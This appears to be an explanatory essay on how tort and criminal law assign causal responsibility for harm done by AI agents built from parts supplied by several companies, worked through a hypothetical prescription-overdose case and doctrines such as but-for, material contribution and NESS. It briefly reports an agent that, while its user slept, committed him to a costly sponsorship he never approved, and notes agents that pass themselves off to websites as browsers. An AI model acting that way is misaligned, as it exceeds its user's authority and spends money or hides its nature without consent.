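# Causal responsibility for harm done by AI systems built from many parts

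## How an AI system with many parts causes harm, and what the law asks

Before a court orders compensation or punishment for harm, it usually has to connect the harm to a person or organisation. Lawyers call this connection causation. It is easy to establish in most accidents, such as when a driver runs a red light and breaks a pedestrian's leg. It is harder to establish when several parties contributed to the harm, when one cause took effect before another could, or when someone intervened between the first mistake and the injury. Harm from an AI system can involve all of these complications at once, because the system's parts often come from companies that have never dealt with one another. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, determines who compensates the victim, and criminal law determines whom the state may punish.

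The problem is most acute with AI agents, systems in which a language model plans steps, calls tools and acts on the results with little human input. An agent books the flight, pays the bill or sends the prescription itself, while a chatbot only produces text that its reader decides how to use.

### An agent at work

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, lists the usual parts of an AI agent. These are a central language model, standing instructions that set the agent's role and limits in ordinary language, a memory, and tools, which are the software the agent uses to read from and write to other systems. Training enables the model to break a task into steps, and shared protocols connect it to tools and to other agents. The harm an agent can do depends largely on what its tools permit. An agent that can only read a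 database may give a wrong answer, while one that can also write to it may introduce errors that affect everyone who uses the database afterwards.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes an agent's work as a sequence of stages. The user gives an instruction. The agent breaks it into subgoals, selects and runs tools, evaluates the results and revises the subgoals if needed. At any stage, the agent's work can depart from what the user meant, what the developer expected, or both.

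Yao's example comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. He had chosen the goal, but the agent had chosen how to pursue it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. The human user keeps "goal autonomy" while the agent has "solution autonomy", so the agent's actions can surprise the person who set the goal.

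One agent's mistake can also spread to other agents. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain in which one agent hallucinates an inventory figure, and the agents downstream then order too much or too little stock. Those later agents may have worked exactly as their makers intended, but used a wrong number.

### Who supplies the parts

The developer trains and supplies the underlying model. It knows the model's limitations and the failures found in testing, but, as Reed and colleagues point out, it does not know how others will use the model. A few developers supply the models for many products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, almost all of which relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families.

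The deployer builds the model into an application and offers or runs it. The deployer also writes the standing instructions, picks the tools, sets the limits and decides which actions need a human's approval, but it cannot inspect the model's inner workings. Reed and colleagues add that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, although they adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs.

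The tool provider supplies a service or data source that the agent calls, such as a payment system or a drug database. It controls little beyond the content and upkeep of that service. It may not know that an agent is calling the service, since six of the 30 agents in the index present themselves to websites as ordinary browsers. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats tools as independent services whose suppliers owe only their best effort to keep the promises they advertise.

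The user gives the agent its task or approves its actions. A user can be a private person or an organisation, and understands its own purposes better than anyone further up the chain, but may not know about a weakness that the developer found a year ago. Finally, the injured third party, whom Reed and colleagues call the "recipient", experiences the result but had no part in producing it. The recipient controls nothing and usually sees only the outcome.

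One company may fill several of these roles. OpenAI supplies both the model and the application for its ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot, a business software company, runs its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and leaves much of the configuration to its customers. Staufer and colleagues describe agents like HubSpot's as a joint product of the platform and the business that uses it, where neither side fully controls or sees what the other contributed. A risk can also arise purely from how two parts interact, so no supplier could have found it by examining its own part.

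Different texts use different names for the roles. Reed and colleagues warn that the EU's AI Act uses "provider" for the developer and "deployer" for what most people would call the user. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Singapore's regulator has since added a distinction between companies that provide a platform and companies that build systems or apps.

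### The dosing case

Medicine is a realistic setting for a worked example. Technically, state and federal laws in the United States do not allow an AI program to handle prescriptions, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived those requirements and that the federal drug regulator has signalled no plan to intervene. Patients in Utah can now use a service named Doctronic to renew about 190 medicines for $4. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes how the pilot phases out human review. The company's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any prescription is sent, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system works alone unless its own rules require a clinician. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests the service received between January and September, and the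 company reports no adverse events.

The dosing case is hypothetical and does not describe Doctronic. A clinic uses an AI agent to renew prescriptions. One patient should take 5 milligrams of a drug each day, but the patient's record mistakenly lists the dose as 50. Four safeguards are meant to keep this error from reaching the patient, but all four fail.

| Party | Safeguard | What happens |
|---|---|---|
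| Developer | The model should query a dose that does not fit the patient's history | The model copies the wrong dose into the prescription |
| Tool provider | A dose-checking service compares each dose with current limits | Its data are out of date, and the dose passes |
| Deployer | A cap in the application blocks any dose above a fixed maximum | The deployer has switched the cap off |
| User (the clinic) | A clinician reads each prescription before approving it | The clinician approves without reading |

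Any one of the four safeguards would have stopped the prescription. The patient takes the overdose and suffers a loss of €100,000. We assume that all four parties were careless, and leave aside how the error got into the record. The case is not set in any particular country, so we can apply English, American or other rules to it.

Small changes to the facts produce four variants:

- In the two-source variant, two tools each supply the wrong dose, and either one would have been enough to produce the overdose.
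- In the unread-warning variant, a tool omits a warning that it should have displayed, but the clinic would not have read the warning anyway.
- In the second-agent variant, another agent would have issued the same prescription an hour later if the first had not.
- In the attacker variant, an outsider broke into the system and altered the record.

The clinic's lapse looks like the plainest of the four, since a person had the prescription on the screen and approved it. It is also the most predictable. IMDA warns of alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has been reliable. It advises organisations to keep approval requests short and to audit whether approvals still work as a check. If the deployer's approval screen buried the dose in a page of raw data, the deployer helped cause the clinic's failure. Reed and colleagues nevertheless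 hold the organisation that uses the system responsible for countering rubber-stamping through training and procedures.

In most US states today, the clinic would be the first to face liability. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, that health care providers remain liable when they use an AI tool, and that hospitals and the leading AI companies are in a "standoff" over who will control agents and answer for them. Doctors want to change who is liable. The American Medical Association has published a brief that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. In November the association went further and asked for legislation to protect physicians when an AI product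 they used as intended injures a patient, according to Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs' AI angst*. That wording would probably not protect the clinic in the dosing case, because an approval step is not intended to be used without reading what is being approved.

### What the patient has to prove

The patient's most obvious claim is in negligence, the branch of tort law that deals with carelessness. The patient must prove five things against each defendant separately. In the claim against the deployer, the first is that the deployer owed this patient a duty to take care. The second is breach, meaning that switching off the cap fell below the standard of a reasonable company in that position. The third is factual cause, meaning that the breach in fact contributed to the overdose. The fourth is that the injury falls within the scope of liability, the legal limit on which factual causes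 count. The fifth is damage of a kind that the law compensates, here the €100,000.

In a civil case, the patient has to show that each fact is more likely than not. This standard is called the balance of probabilities, or the preponderance of the evidence in American law. A judge will ordinarily treat it as proved that the missing cap contributed to the overdose if they think it 51% likely, but not if they think it 49% likely. Evidence from inside the system is therefore valuable, and the patient starts with none of it. The index found detailed traces of an agent's actions in only 10 of the 30 products.

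The third step requires more than an injury that happened while the defendant was being careless. *Causation in the Law*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a motorist who drives negligently and injures another road user. In many legal systems, the victim must show that the negligence itself caused the injury, not just that the motorist caused it while driving negligently. Running the service without a cap is the deployer's breach, but its liability also depends on whether the missing cap made a difference to this prescription.

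Factual cause and scope of liability are easy to confuse, and American lawyers long called the second "proximate cause". The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence US courts, dropped that term in its third *Restatement* of tort law. Steenson (2023) explains that the new text adopts the but-for test for causation and treats the remaining questions as scope of liability. Under the but-for test, a defendant's breach caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. For The Defense's *New Duty and Causation Analysis* (2010) reproduces the rule on scope, which makes a defendant liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful.

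Suppose the pharmacist needs an extra ten minutes to find enough tablets for the tenfold dose, and the patient leaves late and is hit by a car outside. Without the wrong dose, the patient would have been home by then, so the wrong dose is a factual cause of the collision. But a wrong dose is careless because it risks poisoning the patient. The collision is not part of that risk, so the claim for it fails on scope.

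English courts reach similar results in a slightly different way. In *Khan v Meadows* (2021), a doctor's mistaken advice about haemophilia led to the birth of a boy who had both haemophilia and autism. The UK Supreme Court accepted a causal link between the mistake and the birth. But the doctor's advice had concerned only the risk of having a child with haemophilia, so the costs of the autism fell outside her duty, as *Scope of Duty of Care*, a note from the barristers' chambers Farrar's Building, records. Near the start of its analysis, the court considered whether the harm came from the risk the advice concerned, as part of deciding what the duty covered. The American scheme leaves that question until after factual cause.

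Lawyers disagree about whether the scope question is about causation. Those whom the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré called "causal minimalists" think that it mostly is not, and that courts at this stage are making policy choices about who should pay. The entry *Causation in the Law* questions the sharp contrast between policy and causation. It argues that making responsibility depend on what people caused is itself a legal policy, and that a court that distinguishes between kinds of contribution may still be drawing a causal distinction. This matters for the dosing case because the clinic and the developer may seem to be disputing the facts when they agree on all of them.

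### Other routes, and the missing defendant

Product liability starts from the product's condition rather than anyone's conduct. Where liability is strict, meaning that it does not require proof of carelessness, the patient must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, and the manufacturer cannot escape liability by proving that it took care. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal group, that the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers AI inside physical goods but probably not pure software. The Act would therefore probably not cover an agent that exists only as software, like the one in the dosing case.

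Criminal law differs more. The state brings the case to punish the defendant, and the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Most serious offences also require a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness, and the few that rest on carelessness usually require gross carelessness. A defendant can therefore owe the patient the full €100,000 without having committed a crime. The reverse can also happen, because criminal law punishes some attempts that cause no damage, while a negligence claim fails without damage.

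None of these routes makes the agent itself liable, because a defendant needs legal personality, the status that lets someone hold rights and owe duties. Humans, companies and states have it, but AI systems do not. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that under English law an AI system can neither owe a duty nor incur liability. This also limits vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for the wrongs of its employees even when the employer did nothing wrong, because the rule applies only when a person committed the wrong. The clinic may therefore be vicariously liable for the clinician who approved without reading, but not for the agent. Yao notes that in California, a statute known as AB 316 prevents a company that developed, modified or used the system from pleading, as a standalone defence, that the AI acted autonomously.

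## The but-for test and where it fails

To prove factual cause, the patient in the dosing case would normally start with the but-for test. If the overdose would have happened even without a defendant's breach, the claim against that defendant fails, however careless the defendant was. Criminal courts start with the same test. In the English case *R v White* (1910), a man put cyanide in his mother's drink, but she died of heart failure unrelated to the poison. He had not caused her death, so he was guilty only of attempted murder. In *Burrage v United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court interpreted a federal drug statute to include the same test.

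### Why courts start with it

The test is appealing partly because people can use it without legal training. Robertson, in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, compares it to the everyday question "Did I wake you?", by which people mean "Would you still be asleep if I hadn't dropped my shoe?"

The test also ties liability to making a difference. If the deployer's care would have changed nothing, its carelessness did not leave the patient worse off, and it is hard to explain why the deployer should pay. Robertson notes that causation is central for theorists who see tort law as a way of righting wrongs, but largely dispensable for those who see it as a way of allocating resources efficiently. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) thinks that the but-for test can in principle apply to AI harms, and that a tool's autonomy often has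 no bearing on what caused the loss.

Robertson sets out the comparison in four steps: identifying the injury; identifying the careless conduct; imagining that conduct corrected just enough to make it careful, with nothing else changed; and asking whether the victim would then probably have escaped the injury. For a speeding driver, the comparison is with the same driver at a safe speed, not with an empty road.

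The third step is the easiest to get wrong, as the UK Supreme Court's *Davies v Bridgend County Borough Council* (2024) illustrates. Japanese knotweed, an invasive plant, had spread from the council's land into Marc Davies's garden well before 2004. The council was in breach only from 2013, when it should have known of the risk and treated the plant, until 2018. Davies claimed £4,900 because the knotweed would lower his property's value even after treatment. The right comparison keeps the knotweed and removes only the five years of neglect. The property would still have lost the value, so the claim failed. Comparing instead with a garden that never had knotweed would wrongly count the breach as a cause of the loss.

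To test the deployer's breach in the dosing case, we imagine the same agent, the same wrong record and the same careless clinic, but with the cap on. The cap blocks the prescription, so the deployer's breach is a factual cause. The other three lapses also pass the test by the same reasoning, so no party can disprove factual causation by pointing to the others' lapses. Removing the agent would be the wrong comparison, because a clinician renewing the prescription by hand might have copied the same 50 milligrams from the same record.

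This result depends on each safeguard having been one that would have worked. Suppose instead that the clinic's staff dismiss six in ten dose queries without thinking. A better model would have queried the dose, but the query would probably have changed nothing, so the developer's lapse would fail the test on the balance of probabilities.

### Two causes that were each enough

In the two-source variant, two tools each supply the wrong dose. Correcting either tool's data would not prevent the overdose, because the other tool would still produce it, so neither provider's breach passes the but-for test. The patient can still sue the clinic, since a clinician who read the prescription would have stopped it, but each tool provider escapes liability only because the other also supplied the wrong dose.

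This is overdetermination, which American courts faced in a series of cases about merging fires. In *Cook* (1898), a fire started by a railway's sparks merged with another fire, which nobody could trace to a responsible person, and together they burned the plaintiff's property. The Wisconsin Supreme Court did not hold the railway liable, because the other fire would have burned the property anyway. In *Anderson* (1920), a case against the same railway, the Minnesota Supreme Court allowed the jury to hold it liable if its fire was a substantial element in the damage. In *Kingston* (1927), Wisconsin's court held another railway liable for the whole loss where the second fire was also of human origin. The court did not want two wrongdoers to escape liability by blaming each other, but a railway could still avoid liability by proving that the other fire was natural.

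There is real disagreement about whether a natural fire should make a difference. A defender of *Cook* can argue that the owner would have lost the property that day anyway, through nobody's fault, so compensation from the railway leaves the owner better off than if the railway had been careful. Wex Malone, a tort scholar whom Robertson quotes, thought this overlooked the obvious fact that the railway's fire helped burn the property. The same choice arises in the two-source variant if one tool provider was careless and the other had published an error that no reasonable check would have found. The careless provider is still liable under *Anderson*, but would not be under the reasoning in *Cook*.

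### A cause that got there first

In the second-agent variant, another agent would have issued the same prescription an hour later. Suppose a different company runs the second agent, also without a cap. Without the first deployer's breach, the patient would still have taken the overdose, so that breach fails the test. The second deployer's breach fails too, because its agent never issued anything. Yet the patient clearly took the first agent's prescription. Lawyers and philosophers call this preemption.

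One response is to describe the injury more precisely, as an overdose at nine o'clock rather than ten. The first deployer's breach then passes the but-for test, but so does anything else that affected the time, including the pharmacist's promptness in filling the prescription. The more precise description also does little for the patient's compensation, because the patient would have suffered the same €100,000 loss at ten o'clock and so, on this comparison, has lost only an hour.

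The result changes again if both agents run on the same model. A model that flagged unusual doses would have stopped both prescriptions, so the developer's breach is a but-for cause of the harm, but the first deployer's is not. That would be strange, since the first deployer did exactly what made it liable in the original dosing case. It is also realistic, because a few developers supply the models behind most agents.

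English courts have dealt with a related problem, in which a second event would have caused a loss that the victim was already suffering. In *Baker v Willoughby* (1969), a careless driver injured a man's leg. Before the trial, a robber shot the man in the same leg, and surgeons had to amputate it. The driver argued that his liability ended with the shooting because the leg he had damaged no longer existed. The House of Lords disagreed, because the robber would have owed compensation only for the harm he added to an already damaged leg, leaving nobody to pay for the original disability.

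In *Jobling v Associated Dairies* (1981), an employer's carelessness injured a man's back and halved his earning capacity. Three years later, before trial, he developed an unrelated spinal disease that would have stopped him working anyway. The House of Lords ended the employer's liability at that point, because damages for lost earnings have to allow for the ordinary misfortunes of life. The judges criticised the reasoning in *Baker* without overruling it. A common way to reconcile the two cases is to say that a later wrong by someone else does not reduce the first wrongdoer's liability, while a later illness does. This is similar to the distinction between fires in *Kingston*. If the overdose ruined the patient's kidneys, the deployer would remain liable after another company's agent repeated the mistake, but not after the patient developed a disease that would have destroyed the kidneys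 by itself.

### Two safeguards that nobody used

The unread-warning variant is harder because both lapses are omissions. A tool failed to display a warning that the clinic would not have read anyway. Suppose the dose looked normal, so the clinic could have caught the error only by reading the warning. Displaying the warning would not have prevented the harm, because the clinic would have ignored it. A habit of reading warnings would not have prevented it either, because there was no warning to read. Neither lapse is therefore a but-for cause of the harm.

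Robertson discusses an Alabama case with the same structure, *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928). A company hired out a car with no working brakes, and the driver ran into the plaintiff without pressing the brake pedal. The plaintiff sued only the hire company and lost, but under the court's reasoning the driver would not have been liable either.

The but-for test usually handles unread warnings easily. A man who hurts himself by misusing a product, and admits that he would not have read a warning, will probably lose his claim against the manufacturer. That seems fair, since his own habits would have made a warning useless. In the dosing case, however, the patient never had a chance to read anything. The tool provider and the clinic were both careless, and the test lets each rely on the other's carelessness.

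### Treating the wrongdoers as a group

An obvious repair is to apply the test to both wrongdoers together. Without either of the two wrong doses there would have been no overdose, and with working brakes and a driver who used them there would probably have been no collision. The difficulty is to justify the group. American courts have long treated people as a unit when they pursue a common plan to commit a wrong. If eight boys join in a dangerous game of throwing rocks and one unidentified rock hits a passer-by, a court can hold all eight responsible, because each either threw the rock or encouraged the boy who did. (*Summers v Tice*, the famous case of two hunters who fired independently, raises a different problem, because only one of them hit the victim and nobody could tell which.)

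Some courts have stretched the idea of a common design. In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), pollution from 26 mill owners together ruined a creek. No single mill made a noticeable difference, so the but-for test would have cleared all of them. The New York court inferred a common design because each owner knew the others were doing the same thing. That reasoning would be hard to apply to an AI agent's suppliers. They may have contracts with one another, but they agreed to provide a lawful service, and a tool provider may not know that an agent is calling its tool.

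Group treatment also fails in cases of preemption. In the second-agent variant, the patient would have been safe if both deployers had been careful, so the pair passes the test. This wrongly counts as a cause the second deployer, whose agent never issued a prescription. Limiting the group to the fewest wrongdoers whose care would have prevented the harm does not help, because in this variant that group is still the pair.

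William Prosser, who wrote the leading American treatise on torts, proposed a different solution for the brakes case. If the hire company had supplied working brakes, the driver's failure to press the pedal would have been a but-for cause, and the plaintiff could have sued the driver. By supplying a car without working brakes, the company destroyed that claim, so Prosser would have made the company pay for the lost claim instead of the physical injury. He would have held the driver liable in the same way for destroying the claim against the company. In the unread-warning variant, the tool provider would owe the patient the value of a claim against the clinic, which may be less than €100,000 if the clinic has no insurance. Robertson found little academic support for the idea and even less in the courts, and the fifth edition of Prosser's treatise dropped it.

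### The substantial-factor test

The fifth edition turned instead to the substantial-factor test. According to Stapleton's *Factual Causation*, an American court first used the phrase in *Anderson*. The American Law Institute's second *Restatement* gave the test a fairly precise form for overlapping causes, which Robertson reads as having three conditions. The defendant's conduct must have been enough to cause the harm alone, the other cause must also have been enough alone, and the defendant's contribution must have been roughly as large as that of the other cause.

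On those terms the test handles the two-source variant well. Robertson's example is *Sanders v. American Body Armor* (1995), in which a police officer wearing a supposedly bulletproof vest died from two bullet wounds inflicted a split second apart. One bullet hit his abdomen, which the vest did not cover. The other hit his chest, where a working vest would have stopped it. An expert testified that each wound was fatal. The trial judge threw out the claim against the manufacturer because the officer would have died anyway, but the Florida appeal court rejected that reasoning and relied on the substantial-factor test. (It then found for the manufacturer on scope of liability, which Robertson thinks implausible.)

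The test fits the other variants less well. The second *Restatement* described two forces "actively operating", but in one variant the second agent had not yet acted. A brake that nobody pressed is also hard to see as an operating force, although Prosser's successors thought that both parties in the brakes case should have been liable under the test.

The greater problem with the "substantial factor" test was that courts did not confine it to overlapping causes. Robertson complains that they used it whenever several causes made a plaintiff's case difficult. Stapleton found that courts used the phrase in at least four ways: to require that the injury be more than trivial, to restate the but-for test, to cover cases where the but-for test fails because two causes were each sufficient, and to disguise special rules that helped plaintiffs who could not prove what had happened. Juries could not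 tell from the phrase what they had to decide. Stapleton recommended abandoning it, and the American Law Institute agreed in the third *Restatement*.

### Sections 26 and 27 of the third Restatement

Section 27 of the third *Restatement* supplements the but-for test of section 26 with a rule for multiple sufficient causes. If several acts occur, and each would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time without the others, section 27 treats each act as a factual cause. Both tool providers in the two-source variant satisfy this rule, because each tool's error would have been a but-for cause of the overdose without the other tool. Unlike the rule in *Cook*, section 27 applies whether or not the other cause was a natural fire.

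The words "at the same time" exclude the second agent, which would have acted an hour later. Because of those words, the patient also cannot rely on section 27 against the first deployer, so a court would need another reason to hold that deployer liable.

The official commentary goes further than the text, and Robertson objects to this extension. Under the commentary, a defendant's act can be a factual cause even if it was too small to cause the harm alone, as long as it was necessary to at least one "causal set", a combination of acts sufficient to cause the harm. (This is close to the NESS test, which counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the harm.) If it took 20 of the 26 mills to ruin the creek, each mill is a factual cause, because it forms a causal set with any 19 others.

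Robertson tests the causal-set approach with eight people who carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain road. Seven of them each supply 33% of the force needed to push it over, and the eighth, Harriet, supplies 1%. Three of the others together supply only 99%, so a set made up of those three and Harriet needs her 1%. Under the commentary, that makes her a factual cause of the car's destruction. The drafters accept this but would excuse her under scope of liability because her contribution was trivial. Robertson thinks she should not count as a factual cause at all. He had also found no court that used the causal-set approach, which is a problem for a book meant to summarise what courts do.

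Section 27 may also solve the problem of double omissions, if an omission counts as an act. If the clinic had been careful, the missing warning would have been a but-for cause, and if the tool had displayed the warning, the clinic's failure to read it would have been one. Both lapses therefore meet the condition. But the same reasoning would apply to the man who misused a product and never read warnings, whose claim courts are content to dismiss. To keep both results, a court would have to treat a victim's failure to read differently from a second wrongdoer's. That distinction is defensible, but it concerns who deserves compensation rather than what happened.

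### Material contribution, from dust to AI

English law took a different route. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a Scottish appeal to the House of Lords, a workman developed a lung disease after breathing dust at a foundry. Macpherson and Bergin recount in *Material contribution* that some of the dust came from a hammer for which no precaution was available, so the employer was not negligent in using it. The rest came from machines whose extraction equipment the employer had failed to maintain. The workman could not show that he would have stayed healthy without the dust from those machines. Lord Reid considered it enough that this dust had materially contributed to the disease.

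Later courts applied the idea to medical negligence. In *Bailey v Ministry of Defence* (2008), a patient who was too weak to clear her own vomit inhaled it and suffered brain damage. Her weakness came partly from poor hospital care and partly from an illness that was nobody's fault. *Material contribution* (Hughes and Karmel, 2025) explains that she won even though the expert could not say which had contributed more. In *Williams v Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016), a hospital delayed an emergency operation by between 2 hours 20 minutes and 4 hours 15 minutes. The trial judge awarded only $2,000, for the extra suffering before surgery, because he was not satisfied that the delay had caused the patient's complications. Bermuda's Court of Appeal reversed him on causation, and the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for some British territories, upheld that decision.

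These cases leave it unclear whether material contribution is an exception to the but-for test or a way of applying it when evidence is short. The Privy Council took the second view of *Bailey*, reasoning that the patient's total weakness caused her injury and that the hospital was responsible for part of that weakness. The point arose again in *Holmes v Poeton* (2023), a claim that exposure to an industrial solvent had caused Parkinson's disease. The Court of Appeal allowed the doctrine to apply to an "indivisible" disease, one that does not get worse with a larger dose, and so rejected its own earlier judgment in *AB v Ministry of Defence* (2010), as CMS's *Causation of indivisible diseases* reports. The claimant still lost because he had not proved that the solvent had contributed to his disease. According to Murray and Crawford's *Material contribution in fact where do we stand*, Lord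 Justice Stuart-Smith took the view that the doctrine does not cover causes that were not necessary for the harm.

Two later decisions keep the doctrine narrow. In 2025, according to LexisNexis, the Court of Appeal told judges to try the but-for test first and turn to material contribution only if that test could not settle the case for either side. In 2026, the High Court dismissed claims over Covid-19 deaths in care homes. CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* explains that the claimants could show a contribution to the risk of infection but could not connect any infection to a particular breach.

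The 2025 approach would work against the patient in the two-source variant. Because nothing is uncertain there, the but-for test clearly favours each tool provider, and the court would never reach the question of material contribution.

The UKJT takes a more generous view. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the UKJT would apply the doctrine when several parties in breach each contributed to a single harm, and no contribution was necessary or sufficient alone. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) adds the condition that the harm would not have happened without the wrongdoers' collective action. This is the group test with the added requirement that each party contributed. It does not quite fit *Bonnington*, where one source of dust was innocent. The two tool providers do not fit Mishcon de Reya's version either, because each error was sufficient alone,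 although it would be odd to excuse them for contributing more to the harm.

The UKJT gives the example of two waste plants, one run by people and one by an AI system. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the plants as discharging equal amounts of waste, which together take a river's pollution above a threshold. If neither discharge would have crossed the threshold alone, however, each is a but-for cause and the doctrine is unnecessary. The example works with three plants discharging equal amounts, if any two discharges would have crossed the threshold but one alone would not, because then no single discharge was necessary or sufficient.

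Both Mishcon de Reya and Mills & Reeve report that the Supreme Court recently endorsed material contribution as a general principle, but neither names the case. The best candidate is the UK Supreme Court's *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021), about businesses closed during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some of their insurance policies covered losses from disease within a certain distance of the premises. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed the same restrictions without the local cases, so those cases had caused nothing. The court rejected this argument. *The law of causation*, a blog post on the judgment, recounts the court's analogy of twenty people who push a bus over a cliff when thirteen would have been enough. No individual was necessary or sufficient, yet it would be absurd to say that nobody caused the fall. In the same way, each case of the disease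 could be a cause of the restrictions.

The bus example is Robertson's car example with more people, and the court's answer undercuts his complaint that judges do not reason this way. Stapleton's *Unnecessary and Insufficient Factual Causes* (2023) goes further, arguing that the law has a single concept of factual cause, which has long included causes that are neither necessary nor sufficient. Teng and Williams's *Beyond but for once more* cites a 2024 Court of Appeal decision that followed the approach in *Arch*, but both were insurance cases. A court could require a closer connection to the harm for a tool provider, which is liable because it did wrong, than for an insurer, which is liable because it promised to cover the risk. *Arch* therefore supports the UKJT's position but does not settle it for negligence.

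If courts extend *Arch* to negligence, the change would matter most for agents that combine many sources. Suppose an agent accepts a dose once three of its five databases agree, and all five are wrong. No single database's error was necessary or sufficient for the agent to accept the dose, so the but-for test would clear all five providers. Under the reasoning in *Arch*, each error could count as a cause. The unread warning would remain a problem, because it is hard to say what a missing warning contributed if nobody would have read it. A patient suing the tool provider in that case would do better with section 27 or Prosser's lost claim.

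## Tests built for overlapping causes: NESS and structural models

In the two-source and second-agent variants, the but-for test clears a careless party because someone else would have caused the same overdose. Legal theorists and computer scientists have developed tests that avoid this result. The legal theorists look for a complete set of conditions that actually produced the harm, and check whether the set would still be complete without the defendant's breach. The computer scientists write the events as equations and change some values while holding others fixed.

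### From Hume to the NESS test

David Hume argued that nobody sees one event making another happen. We believe that sparks cause fires because, in our experience, fires follow sparks when the conditions are right. John Stuart Mill added that an effect can have several sets of sufficient conditions, sometimes on the same occasion. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, traces the NESS test back to these ideas through Hart and Honoré, who applied them to law in a 1959 book.

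The philosopher J. L. Mackie developed a closely related idea, the INUS condition, which is an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. *Causation and the Law* (Fumerton and Kress, 2001) explains it with Mackie's example of a short circuit that sets a house on fire. The short circuit is insufficient alone because a fire also needs other conditions, such as oxygen and fuel. The whole set of conditions is sufficient but unnecessary, since fires start in other ways too. The short circuit is a necessary part of that set because the other conditions would not have started the fire without it.

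Richard Wright, an American legal scholar, developed these ideas into the NESS test in 1985 and removed several earlier restrictions. Mackie had ruled out causes in cases of overdetermination. Hart and Honoré had apparently assumed that a cause must be either necessary for the harm or sufficient without the competing causes. They also declined to apply their test to reasons for acting, which would exclude a tool whose output only gave a clinician a reason to approve a dose.

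In Wright's careful version of the NESS test, a condition contributed to a result if some set of conditions that actually existed was sufficient for the result, and the set would not have been sufficient without that condition. If a woman with a pink ribbon in her hair carelessly starts a fire, the ribbon is not a cause, because the conditions sufficient for the fire would still be sufficient without it.

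### Two tools and two agents

To test one tool provider in the two-source variant, we list the conditions that led to the overdose and leave the other tool off the list. The tool supplied 50 milligrams, the agent copied the figure, no cap blocked it, the clinician approved without reading, and the patient took the tablets. All of this happened, and it was enough for an overdose. If we cross out the tool's wrong dose, the rest of the list is no longer enough. The provider's error is therefore a cause, and the same steps give the same answer for the other provider. (Each of two merging fires is a cause for the same reason.)

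The missing cap is on both lists, and neither list would be sufficient for the harm without it. The deployer's breach therefore passes both the NESS test and the but-for test.

In the second-agent variant, a list for the second deployer would have to include its agent issuing the prescription and the patient taking those tablets. Neither happened, so the second deployer's missing cap is not a cause. Everything on the first deployer's list did happen, and the list would not be sufficient for the harm without the missing cap, so the first deployer's breach is a cause.

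Wright calls this requirement causal sufficiency. Every step of the process must have occurred, up to the harm. In his example, Bob puts a deadly poison in Mary's tea, but Dave shoots and kills her before she drinks it. Bob did not cause her death, because she never drank the poison. This remains true even if the poison would have killed her at the same instant, so Wright does not need to distinguish deaths by when they occur.

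Wright treats whether the first deployer must pay as a separate question from whether it caused the overdose. Courts generally decide who must pay as in *Kingston*, excusing a defendant only if the other sufficient cause was innocent. The second deployer was careless too, so the first would have to pay. By separating the two questions, a court could reach the same result as in *Cook* without denying that the railway's fire burned the property.

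### Warnings, brakes and switches

The NESS test is harder to apply to the unread-warning variant. The missing warning and the clinic's habit of ignoring warnings were each enough on their own to let the dose through.

In many such cases, courts have cleared the party that failed to supply the safeguard. Wright's examples include a hotel that had no fire escape, where the guest never looked for one, and a manufacturer that supplied poor instructions with its fireplace, which the carpenter never read. In 1985 he explained these results by arguing that bad brakes have an effect only if somebody presses the pedal. David Fischer, another legal scholar, pointed out that the argument works equally well in reverse, since failing to press the pedal matters only if the brakes work.

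Wright conceded in 2001 that his explanation had been too brief, and added the idea of causal priority. A safeguard comes into operation only when somebody tries to use it, so if nobody tries, its condition doesn't matter. On this view, the clinic's failure to read is a cause of the overdose and the missing warning is not. But if the clinic had stopped looking because it knew the tool no longer displayed warnings, the missing warning would be a cause, since it would explain why nobody looked.

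Where neither omission has priority, both are causes. In Hart and Honoré's example, two people both had to turn off a switch to prevent a fire, and neither did. The same situation would arise if an agent blocked a dose only when two checking services both flagged it, and neither did.

Causal priority suits brakes better than warnings. Brakes respond after a driver presses the pedal, but a warning has to appear before anyone can read it, and a good one attracts the attention of people who were not looking. Fischer put the safeguard first and its use second. For a warning that fills the screen, his order seems at least as natural as Wright's, and it would make the tool provider the cause instead of the clinic.

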